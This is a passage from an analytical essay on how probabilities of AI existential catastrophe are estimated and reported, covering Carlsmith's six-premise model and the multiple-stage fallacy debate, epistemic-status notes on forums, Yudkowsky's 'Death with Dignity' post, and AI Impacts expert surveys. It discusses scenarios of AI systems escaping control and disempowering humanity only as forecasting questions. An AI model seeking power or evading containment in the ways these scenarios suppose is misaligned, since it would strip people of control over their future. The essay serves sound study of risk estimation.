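When asked for the chance that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The two figures can differ even if everyone multiplied correctly. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, so multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the three people's own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. Some superforecasters may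 also have estimated the conclusion directly and given a higher figure than their own answers on the premises implied.

They also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to match people across most mental work, arrives by 2070. Conditional on that, they gave a 6% chance that AGI out of human control causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply about a 2.4% chance that both happen. The 6% isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%, because it assumes AGI arrives by 2070 and covers 130 more years.

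Carlsmith moved only "somewhat" towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how good their record was on questions so far ahead, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he acknowledged that he would have become more confident if they had given higher numbers, so to be consistent he had to become somewhat less confident when they gave lower ones. He compared himself with the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who still disagreed with superforecasters after long argument.

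### Whether 5% is a cautious number

When Carlsmith first posted a draft online, one commenter pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that it won't happen, which seemed to the commenter far too confident. The commenter thought that if the danger were real, a long and careful study of it should not conclude that it was so unlikely. The commenter also suspected that people who write publicly about AI risk tend to choose low figures to sound moderate rather than alarmist.

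Carlsmith was open to 5% being too low, though at other times it struck him as too high. But he denied that such a low estimate was suspect in itself. Suppose Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. If he is right this time, the world may look exactly as it does now, and a sensible person will still have given him low odds. Carlsmith said he would raise his estimate if, for instance, people with a good record of predicting such events decades ahead thought this one likely. He agreed that people deciding what precautions to take should pay particular attention to the high estimates, but he treated that as a separate question from his best guess.

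The commenter was right about the arithmetic. Someone who says "only 5%" is making a strong claim about safety, even if the low number seems modest. But most of us are more than 95% confident that any given detailed story about 2070 won't come true, and we are usually right. Whether this story is more likely than most depends on the evidence for its premises, so the commenter's point can't settle what the number should be.

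### The multiple-stage fallacy

The most common complaint about Carlsmith's method is that multiplying many moderate probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Critics call this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Carlsmith knew of the complaint and described three ways a many-step estimate can go wrong.

When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Ignoring the other steps, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance, and after both have happened the third has an 89% chance. Multiplying 50%, 82% and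 89% gives the correct answer, 36.5%, which is nearly three times as high.

The number of steps can also affect the answer, because people dislike giving very high probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80% can get no more than 51% from three steps, 26% from six and 11% from ten, whatever the subject. Soares thought this had happened to Carlsmith, and feared that the figures were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". If "reasonable uncertainty" pulls every credence towards one half, the probability of a six-step argument's conclusion tends towards 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and that of a three-step argument's towards 1 in 8. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

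The 5% falls in this range, but this is weak evidence because many honest estimates would too. Carlsmith also got about 5% from his three-premise version, whereas a habit of saying "one half" for each premise would have produced 12.5%. That comparison is weak evidence too, because he deliberately made the two sets of figures consistent and admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

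Finally, the conclusion may come true even if a premise is false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith accepted this, which is why he called the product of his probabilities a lower bound. In his replies to Soares, he doubted that such cases made up half of the total risk. If they did, his original figure would rise to about 10%, a substantial increase but still far below 77%.

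A survey by Bates allows a rough test of how much splitting the risk into steps lowers people's estimates. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, he asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a modified version of Carlsmith's premises, which assumed that someone invents AGI and had no 2070 deadline. He also asked them for the overall risk directly. Their average direct answer was 23.2%, while the averages for the individual steps multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The step-by-step estimate was therefore about a fifth lower in the whole group and a quarter lower among those 14. The comparison isn't exact, because a product of averages can differ from an average of products, and people who have just answered the separate questions may adjust their overall answer to match. But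 it gives no sign of an effect large enough to explain the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates.

Another reader checked the reviewers' probabilities for the fallacy and found that their answers to different premises tended to be correlated. Reviewers who expected alignment to be hard also tended to expect a takeover if things went wrong. A general belief, such as that AI abilities will jump suddenly, could raise both answers. The reader warned that the sample was so small that the result deserved almost no trust. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't prove that any reviewer had made a mistake, since a pessimist may have correctly conditioned each answer on the earlier premises. But it does suggest that someone who would be surprised to find the early premises true should, when assuming them, also reconsider the general beliefs behind their later estimates.

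Some defenders of the method think that the name "fallacy" has done harm. If the conditional probabilities are right, their product is the chance that every step happens. Mistakes come from wrong conditional probabilities, or from treating an optional step as a required one. Anyone who objects to an estimate therefore has to say which probability is wrong or which route to the outcome is missing. The same applies to objections to a five-stage estimate that a critic later made against Yudkowsky and Soares.

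Carlsmith pointed out that people who guess the conclusion's probability directly can overlook how many things have to happen first. Forecasters often break a question into stages for this reason. A vivid story about a war, for example, can make people forget that several separate decisions must all go the wrong way.

### Which outcome needs everything to go right

Soares also objected to Carlsmith treating catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that several things must all be true for it to happen. This makes humanity's safety disjunctive, meaning that the failure of any one of Carlsmith's premises is enough for it.

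Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms to guard against bias from gloomy wording. The three-premise version gives a 35% chance that people can't build APS systems by 2070. If they can, it gives a 65% chance that alignment isn't much harder than the alternative. If alignment is much harder, it gives an 80% chance that the systems still don't cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of these holds is about 95%. Soares replied that this merely repeats the original calculation. Someone who says "50%" at every step will get a high chance of survival, 7 in 8 with three steps and 63 in 64 with six.

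Soares countered the conjunctive account of doom with one in which survival requires several conditions to hold together. In his illustration, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own figures; he used them to show that the same moderate-sounding numbers can make either outcome look unlikely.

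Lifland reached a similar objection by thinking about board games, where good players work towards positions they are likely to win from. He thought forecasters should ask how humanity could reach a lasting state in which nobody deploys a disastrous system. Carlsmith's wording makes it easy to imagine one system or one group of systems, but there may be many developers. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one did would be 64%.

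Carlsmith found Soares's reframing helpful but noticed that it had the same weakness as his own argument. Humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, or with a mediocre research culture and an easy problem, so 22.5% is too low unless survival needs all three conditions. He told Lifland that asking for a good long-term future would bring in too many other matters, including people's misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which no one deploys such systems is important and that he could have emphasized it more.

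Carlsmith thinks a good breakdown should reflect an argument's "true conjunctiveness". The prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires several unlikely things to happen, so the product of their probabilities should be tiny. In other cases one underlying fact drives several steps. Soares had cited the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning a presidential nomination as an example of the fallacy. If what mattered was whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, Carlsmith said, then a forecaster should make that a premise and estimate its probability directly. This seems the best of the proposed remedies, though it depends on the forecaster spotting the common cause in time.

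Disjunctive arguments can lead to the opposite error. If a disaster could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a true chance of 1%, the total chance is 10%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 5% for anything will give each one 5% and get a total of 50%. People rarely do this sum in public. More often they call the case for a danger "disjunctive" and leave readers with the impression that the total is high, which is harder to check than Carlsmith's six numbers.

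### What a single estimate hides

Carlsmith gives each credence as a single figure, so 40% could express either a settled judgement or uncertainty between very low and very high values. Bates tried to show what happens when an author keeps the full range of values. He borrowed his method from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when they seem to have so many places to arise.

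He picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each premise, and multiplied the answers together. Repeating this 5,000 times gave 5,000 possible levels of risk. About half were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. Their simple average was about 15%, not far from the 18.7% he had got by multiplying the average answers.

The results cluster at the low end because a high draw can't make up for a low one. Four premises at 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth draw of 10% lowers the product to 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves it there. This clustering depends on wide disagreement. When Bates started from Carlsmith's own figures and let each vary by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's 5%.

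Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of his 5,000 results (the 5,000th root of their product). This is a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 31%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 16%, but the geometric mean is only 5.6%. Bates conceded that people could dispute whether 1.6% gave fair betting odds, and he put more weight on the spread of his results. For someone placing a single bet on his model, the average of the results, about 15%, is the better number.

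The spread of Bates's results may also be too narrow. He built each simulated world by randomly picking answers from different people, so one world may combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of whether humans could contain a rogue system. If the same people tend to be pessimistic about both, this method produces too few worlds at the extremes. Bates admitted that it was "incredibly brittle" when the premises are correlated, and the reviewers' figures had shown some signs of correlation.

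Bates argued more convincingly that a middling average can hide two very different situations. A funder who hears "15%" may plan for a moderate danger, but on his figures the danger is more likely to be either slight or much worse. He advised funders to spend more on finding out which, and thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI system already trying to take power.

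## Epistemic-status notes at the top of forum essays

Carlsmith spread his warnings about his 5% estimate through a long report, where a hurried reader could miss them. On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, authors often put such warnings at the top of a post, in a line that begins "Epistemic status:". *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the EA Forum, borrows a definition from Urban Dictionary that covers how confident the author is, how much reputation she will stake on the post, and what tests its thesis has passed.

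The real notes collected in the explainer show that authors follow that definition loosely. One author admits to only a year in a junior job, another to about five hours' work, and a third to "highly motivated reasoning". Another note reads, in full, "Divine revelation". Few of these notes indicate whether the author thinks a conclusion is possible or probable. Users also disagree about what a note is for. One LessWrong commenter argued that it should give the reasons for confidence rather than the amount, so "it's written in a textbook" would be a perfectly good epistemic status.

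### From personal sites to the forums

The practice seems to have started on personal websites. In *Epistemic State*, the pseudonymous blogger muflax (2011) explained that the site's pages were labelled so that old texts could be kept after a change of mind without seeming to be endorsed. Each label recorded whether muflax still believed the text, believed part of it, or had never believed it. An essay could therefore be labelled "believed" whether it argued that something was possible or certain.

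Gwern says in *About This Website* that he "stole the idea" of these notes from muflax, and Issa Rice took it from Gwern. Gwern replaced muflax's degrees of belief with eight words, from "certain" down to "impossible", adapted from a list of estimative words for intelligence analysts. He put "possible" between "likely" and "unlikely", where the original list has a phrase for chances a little better or worse than even. Kent had wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they had no basis for giving odds. Gwern also uses the same scale for how much support an essay has and for the probability that its main ideas are correct, which the IPCC tells its authors to keep separate.

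Scott Alexander made the note more popular on his blog Slate Star Codex. In a guide to the practice, Appleton calls him one of the earliest well-known bloggers to use it. According to quanticle, a LessWrong user, Alexander got the idea from Gwern. Alexander dropped the fixed scale and wrote his notes in his own words, from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original".

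By August 2018, epistemic-status notes were common enough on LessWrong that Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed giving them their own field. One motive was a recent post by Sarah Constantin, who had written much more confidently than she felt. When readers complained, she said that trying to sound modest enough made it harder to think. With a separate field, an author could write boldly and then report her confidence.

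In the comments, quanticle supported the proposal only if authors had to choose from a list, because they had come to use free text for "witticism and signalling". A list would make notes easier to compare. But an author who picks "likely" from it can't specify which of her claims is likely, and in an essay about AI risk that is often what the reader most needs to know.

### What a 75% covers

A LessWrong post on the multiple-stage fallacy, the complaint that Soares made about Carlsmith's method, opens with a number. Its author is "reasonably confident (75%) that these claims are largely correct". The post contains at least five claims:

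- Splitting a forecast into stages and multiplying gives answers that are systematically too low.
- People exaggerate how much of the error comes from overlooked routes to the same outcome.
- Forecasters nearly always underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated.
- The main reason is that forecasters are slow to trust a rival whose predictions keep coming true.
- In a formal model of ideal reasoning, the reasoner does learn to trust such a source.

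A single 75% can't describe the author's confidence in all of these claims, because they need very different kinds of support. The author offers a proof of the last one, while the claim about the main reason is a judgement about psychology. For the claim about correlated stages, the author cites weak evidence from Carlsmith's reviewers.

It is also unclear whether the 75% applies to each of the five claims or to all five together. If the claims are independent, a 75% chance of each being right gives only a 24% chance that all five are. For all five to have a 75% chance of being right together, each would need a chance of about 94%. The phrase "largely correct" adds to the ambiguity, since an author could be wrong about one of the five claims and still fairly say that the post was largely correct.

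A hurried reader might also take the 75% for the chance of an AI takeover, which is the post's main example. The author gives no probability for that. Confidence in an argument and the probability of an outcome are related like this:

P(takeover) = P(argument right) × P(takeover if it is right) + P(argument wrong) × P(takeover if it is wrong)

Suppose a reader has estimated a 5% chance of takeover by multiplying probabilities, and would triple it to 15% if she were sure that the post was right. If she gives the post a 75% chance of being right, she should settle on 12.5% (0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 5%). A second reader, who starts from 0.2% and would also triple it, should settle on 0.5%. Both have accepted the author's 75%, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 25. The author's percentage measures confidence in the argument, so an author could also be 95% confident in an argument that the danger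 is negligible.

A percentage at the top makes even less sense when the argument already contains one. A commenter on the EA Forum gave the example of someone who wants to work on AI risk because there is a 1% chance of saving trillions of lives. That argument already allows for a 99% chance of failure, so it is unclear what adding "60% confident" would mean. The commenter suggested naming the assumption most likely to make the argument fail. For instance, the author could say that the argument depends on AI abilities rising very fast, and that they are 60% confident this will happen. The number then applies to one premise, as Carlsmith's numbers did, and a reader who disagrees knows which premise to check first.

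### A worldview in which the risk is high

An EA Forum summary of Carlsmith's case has a more useful note, without numbers. Its author writes that the essay is in places framed as an argument that the risk is high, but is better understood as an "explanation of the worldview in which the risk is high", or as a rough model for estimating the risk. The author adds that readers who would choose very different probabilities may still find the model worth working through.

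This note marks the essay as a summary of what people with a particular worldview believe and how their beliefs fit together. A reader can agree that the summary is accurate and still think the worldview is false, much as an atheist can write a good account of Catholic doctrine. Readers therefore shouldn't cite the summary as independent evidence that AI is dangerous.

The two descriptions in the note aren't equivalent, though. A worldview in which the risk is high already includes the conclusion, whereas a model's estimate depends on the probabilities people put into it. When the superforecasters assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises, they got 0.2%. "A model for estimating the risk" is therefore the weaker description, and the better one for a reader who hasn't made up her mind.

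The note's main fault is that it is a footnote to the opening paragraph, while the main text often reads like advocacy. The summary's author calls the difficulty of preventing AI systems from disempowering humanity "deeply troubling", and says there are strong reasons to avoid deploying misaligned systems. The closing sentence is more careful: "If Carlsmith is right", people now alive face a substantial existential risk. The text attributes the main estimates to Carlsmith by name, but a reader who skips the footnotes could easily suppose that the summary's author shares them.

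### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy on LessWrong. He wrote that it was "obvious at this point" that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, and that survival was "unattainable". He argued that people should therefore aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles a very small chance of survival adds one "bit" of dignity.

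The definition shows that he didn't mean his zeros literally. He wrote that doubling humanity's chances would take them only "from 0% to 0%", but a true zero has no log odds and stays zero when doubled, while going from 0.1% to 0.2% earns almost exactly one bit. He also distinguished what was possible from what he expected. He replied "In principle, yes" to the question of whether enough dignity might mean that humanity doesn't die at all, then told readers not to expect it.

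Up to that point a careful reader could tell that Yudkowsky thought survival was possible but extremely unlikely. The confusion came from the date and the last of the imagined questions, which asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" he answered, and then called the post a preview of what he might need to say later if things got that desperate. When the questioner pressed him, he told them to work out what was true. He had introduced this exchange as an "easy line of retreat" for people who might panic.

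Readers interpreted the post differently. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, took it as a sincere statement that humanity is "very likely doomed" and objected only to the attitude it recommended. One commenter needed a long time to decide whether the post gave Yudkowsky's real views or his guess at what he would think in some likely future. Another suspected that the joke gave him plausible deniability for extreme claims with little argument behind them. *MIRI’s Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* later recalled that many in the community thought Yudkowsky's post was bad.

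A colleague at MIRI answered the suspicious commenter in a reply that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. The colleague said that the jokes were the title and the answer about April Fool's Day. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, though phrases like "0%" were colloquial, and the post was *not* a preview of something he might need to say later. The colleague also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%. Only five of its researchers had replied to a survey a year earlier, and they put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five thus left humanity at least a 30% chance, which readers were unlikely to guess from a title announcing MIRI's strategy.

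As a good epistemic-status note should, that reply separated the jokes from the assertions, and Yudkowsky's credence from his colleagues'. But it was in a thread of more than 500 comments, and people who read only the post had to guess. Some of them took the doom entirely seriously. One said the post had brought them to tears, and another blamed it for months of poor mental health and complained about the "weird April Fools but not April Fools framing".

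### One line for a whole essay

An epistemic-status note can give a separate confidence level for each claim. Zuegel (2018), in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, claims high confidence about her own experience and "mid-high confidence" that it generalises to other people. *Epistemic status* recommends separate notes for the sections of a long post. It also advises people to link the phrase to an explanation, and a two-sentence note on that advice gives three levels of confidence. The author thinks the harm from unexplained jargon is real, isn't sure that it is large, and is pretty confident that more people should add the link. Many authors still write a single line for everything, so a reader has to guess whether "pretty confident" applies to the thesis, the steps leading up to it, or an aside about timelines.

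A note at the top is also lost when someone quotes a paragraph from the middle, even word for word, and it may be the essay's only hedge. Bostrom's "might" was in the same sentence as the claim, so anyone who removed it had to alter his words. A commenter on the EA Forum was fairly sure of having seen people cite LessWrong and Slate Star Codex posts as more authoritative than their disclaimers allowed, but couldn't remember which posts. This is weak evidence, though it is what one would expect. Because a quotation can omit the note, the explainer advises very uncertain authors to say so in the body as well, clearly and more than once.

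### Whether the notes excuse loose claims

Zuegel defends the notes as an easy way to publish ideas the writer is unsure about. She had written an essay claiming that totalitarian government might make sense in very small states, with Singapore as her example. She could argue the opposite equally well and leaned towards it, so the essay sat in a folder for years. But she noticed she was happy to discuss the idea with a friend, because in conversation she could say how unsure she was. A note let her do the same in print. She admits that she began using notes as a "hack" for publishing half-baked ideas, and that they are a blunt tool. But she thinks they let people explore odd ideas without staking their identity on them, and help readers find the exact step they disagree with.

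People discussing AI risk need to be able to make arguments like that, since somebody has to work out a strange possibility before anyone can estimate how likely it is. Notes can also stop a group from counting the same evidence twice. *Epistemic status* describes three people, where the second believes something only because the first does. The third sees two believers and defers to them, and the first two then grow more confident because the third agrees. If the second person had published a note saying where the belief came from, the third would have counted one opinion instead of two.

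The journalist Ezra Klein doubts that readers use the notes this way. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a note of "60%" on top of "5,000 words of super aggressive argumentation". He asked whether it makes readers careful, or makes them think the author is so rational and self-critical that they can believe him totally. He also thought people were pulling such percentages "out of thin air". Gordon Seidoh Worley, commenting on Raemon's proposal, objected that authors should just write better and deal with their uncertainty in the body of the text. He discovered what he thought by finding words that fit his actual confidence, so an author who relies on a label instead may never work out what they think.

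Worley's advice suits a finished argument better than an exploratory one. Constantin found the same discipline a hindrance, and under it Zuegel's essay on Singapore would presumably still be unpublished. But Worley's objection applies to an author who writes "AI will kill everyone" throughout and "just thinking out loud" at the top. Such an author gets the attention a forecast attracts and can retreat to the note when asked for evidence. The explainer, which generally favors notes, makes the milder criticism that they can give authors false confidence that they have hedged enough.

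An experiment could settle whether Klein is right to worry. Researchers could give people the same essay with and without its note, then ask how likely they think the conclusion is and how far they trust the author. The answers would show whether a note such as "Epistemic status: 60%" makes readers more cautious, less cautious or neither. Nobody in this dispute cites such a test, and there may not be one.

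## Credences from expert surveys and how they were retold

Surveys have produced some of the most quoted numbers about AI risk, and these numbers are more easily separated from their questions than a percentage at the top of a forum post is from its essay. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts warned respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked only for their "current best guesses".

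### The extinction questions

In 2022 AI Impacts asked some of its survey respondents one of two questions about extinction. The first asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 the group added a third question, which repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years" at the end. Each respondent saw at most one of the three.

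For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people with recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. It got 738 responses, some partial, a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

| Cause named in the question | Survey | Answers | Median | Mean |
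|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Writers describing the same 1,321 people may therefore report that researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16%, depending on whether they use the median or the mean.

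The median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind. A consistent person couldn't rate the first as more probable, because losing control is one way AI advances could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the difference might be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that the more specific story might have seemed more likely because it matched people's picture of how things go wrong. Noise became a poor explanation in 2023, when a survey of several times as many people produced the same medians. The means differed by 3.2 points that year, and chance would produce a gap that large between groups of that size less than one time in a hundred.

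Adding a deadline of 100 years hardly changed the answers. Perhaps most respondents expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the date.

AI Impacts also asked a conditional question. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, lower than the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, even though the assumption removes any doubt about whether people will build such machines. One likely reason is that people give each outcome a smaller share when they have to fit five of them into 100%.

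Wording made a larger difference to dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart, and they count such effects as evidence that the researchers' forecasts may be inaccurate.

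### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 several prominent people claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin named the technology critic Tristan Harris, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark among them, and said the claim wasn't true. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also published a fact-check of the claim.

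Whether the claim is true depends on which 2022 question it refers to. The median for losing control of AI was 10%, so at least half of the people who answered that question gave 10% or more. But only 162 people answered it, so half is about 81 people, not half of all 738 respondents. The conditional question had 559 answers, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction only as an example. The question closest to the claim asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. The median of its 149 answers was 5%, so fewer than half of those people gave 10% or more.

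Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered objections about how few people had answered the extinction questions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly using the 2023 survey. She explained that the numbers were small because AI Impacts shows most questions to a random part of the sample, which lets it ask more questions, and not because people skipped them. On average, 96% of those who see an ordinary question answer it. The smaller groups are therefore fair samples of everyone who took the survey.

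Her reply answers most of this objection. A random sample of 162 can estimate a share of one half to within about 8 percentage points, which is imprecise but hardly misleading. Her reply doesn't help with the 83% of researchers who didn't respond in 2022, because they didn't drop out at random. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who is unconnected with the fact-check, was invited to the 2023 survey and ignored it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guessed that such surveys attract junior people who get less email and people "keen to have their voices heard".

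Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents with no obvious interest in the subject. Among those who had discussed the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. The invitations also didn't mention risk. This evidence makes it unlikely that worried researchers produced the 5% by volunteering in large numbers, though it can't show how people who didn't take part would have answered.

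Even with a perfect sample, how the result sounds would depend on which half of the respondents a writer mentions. A median of 10% means that half gave 10% or more and that half gave 10% or less. Both summaries are accurate, but only the first became a slogan. In the same 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%.

The slogan also left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as the surveyors themselves had done. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* refers to "human extinction" and gives the full wording in a footnote. It uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, for the other question, and one reader at first explained the two medians by assuming x-risk was the broader category. Grace later acknowledged that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some of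 their written comments suggest it was a small part.

Extinction is very different from humanity permanently losing control of its future, since everyone may still be alive in the second case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction, and that anyone predicting extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors.

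News reports of the 2023 results made other mistakes. Gizmodo said scientists saw a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but 5% was the median for the question about AI advances in general. The median for the question about losing control was 10%. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, although the mean was 16.2%. Both reports understated the survey's figures, so retelling a survey doesn't always make the risk sound worse.

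### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results, which the group collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, or 10%. The group analysed 1,580 of them after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

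The median probability for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share become more worried. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

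The claim that Sundin rejected in 2023 is therefore a fair summary of the later survey, as long as it includes disempowerment. Portfolio's summary did include it, and the article explained that the figures are expert guesses about something without precedent, not probabilities calculated from observed frequencies. It also cited a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

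These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The surveyors also thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the conferences than they used to. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the people building the most advanced systems now believe.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the survey's question and got the same number the experts gave. Researchers have already used such models as stand-ins for human respondents, but the models learn from text that may include these surveys and the articles about them. Their agreement with the experts could therefore be repetition, and shouldn't count as an independent estimate.

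### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast a range of threats to humanity over several months. Some were superforecasters, and others were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war or disease. Survey respondents usually answer once, alone and in a few minutes, but these participants forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters or specialists, and then in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for forecasting well.

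The median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Months of discussion barely narrowed this eightfold gap. The groups probably started from different assumptions about how readily the world changes, which arguments about AI alone would not remove. If each group had only lacked some of the other's arguments, the discussion should have brought them closer. Critics of quantification have since cited the gap to argue against giving governments such figures at all.

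IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported only that an earlier tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent". The forecasters with the best records had given a figure about one-eighth as high. A summary needs both figures, because a reader who saw only the first would suppose that the participants had roughly agreed.

### Asking for odds instead of a percentage

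The tournament's organisers also tested members of the public, and found that the way people are asked to answer can affect their estimates more than who they are. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart when the researchers asked in different ways. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. The people who gave the much lower estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

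Because the researchers changed both the examples and the answer format, this comparison can't show which change lowered the estimates. The lightning example may have led people to think in tiny odds. A percentage box may have the opposite effect, since it encourages whole-number answers, and the smallest one above zero is 1 in 100.

Grace considered whether AI researchers who say 5% might also mean something far smaller. She thought this unlikely, because someone who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which would be strange ways to express a minuscule chance. She added that she knew of only one study that had found the effect, and that nobody had shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

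These are good replies to the idea that 5% is a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. They are less convincing against the possibility that many people have no number in mind until asked, and then construct one from whatever is in the question. Grace's evidence is that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't. But people who find the risk alarming are also more likely to keep thinking about it. A direct test would be to give AI researchers the lightning example and the "1 in X" format, then compare their answers with answers to the usual question.

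Some surveys differ in so many ways that comparing their results shows little about the effect of format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40–60% band. But the respondents had chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers did. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

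### What p(doom) leaves open

AI Impacts published its questions, but people who state a p(doom) in an interview or a post often don't specify the event, the date or the conditions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates ranging from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning). Much of this gap must be real disagreement, but gaps between less extreme figures can come from the missing details.

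| Who | Credence | Event | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated | None stated |
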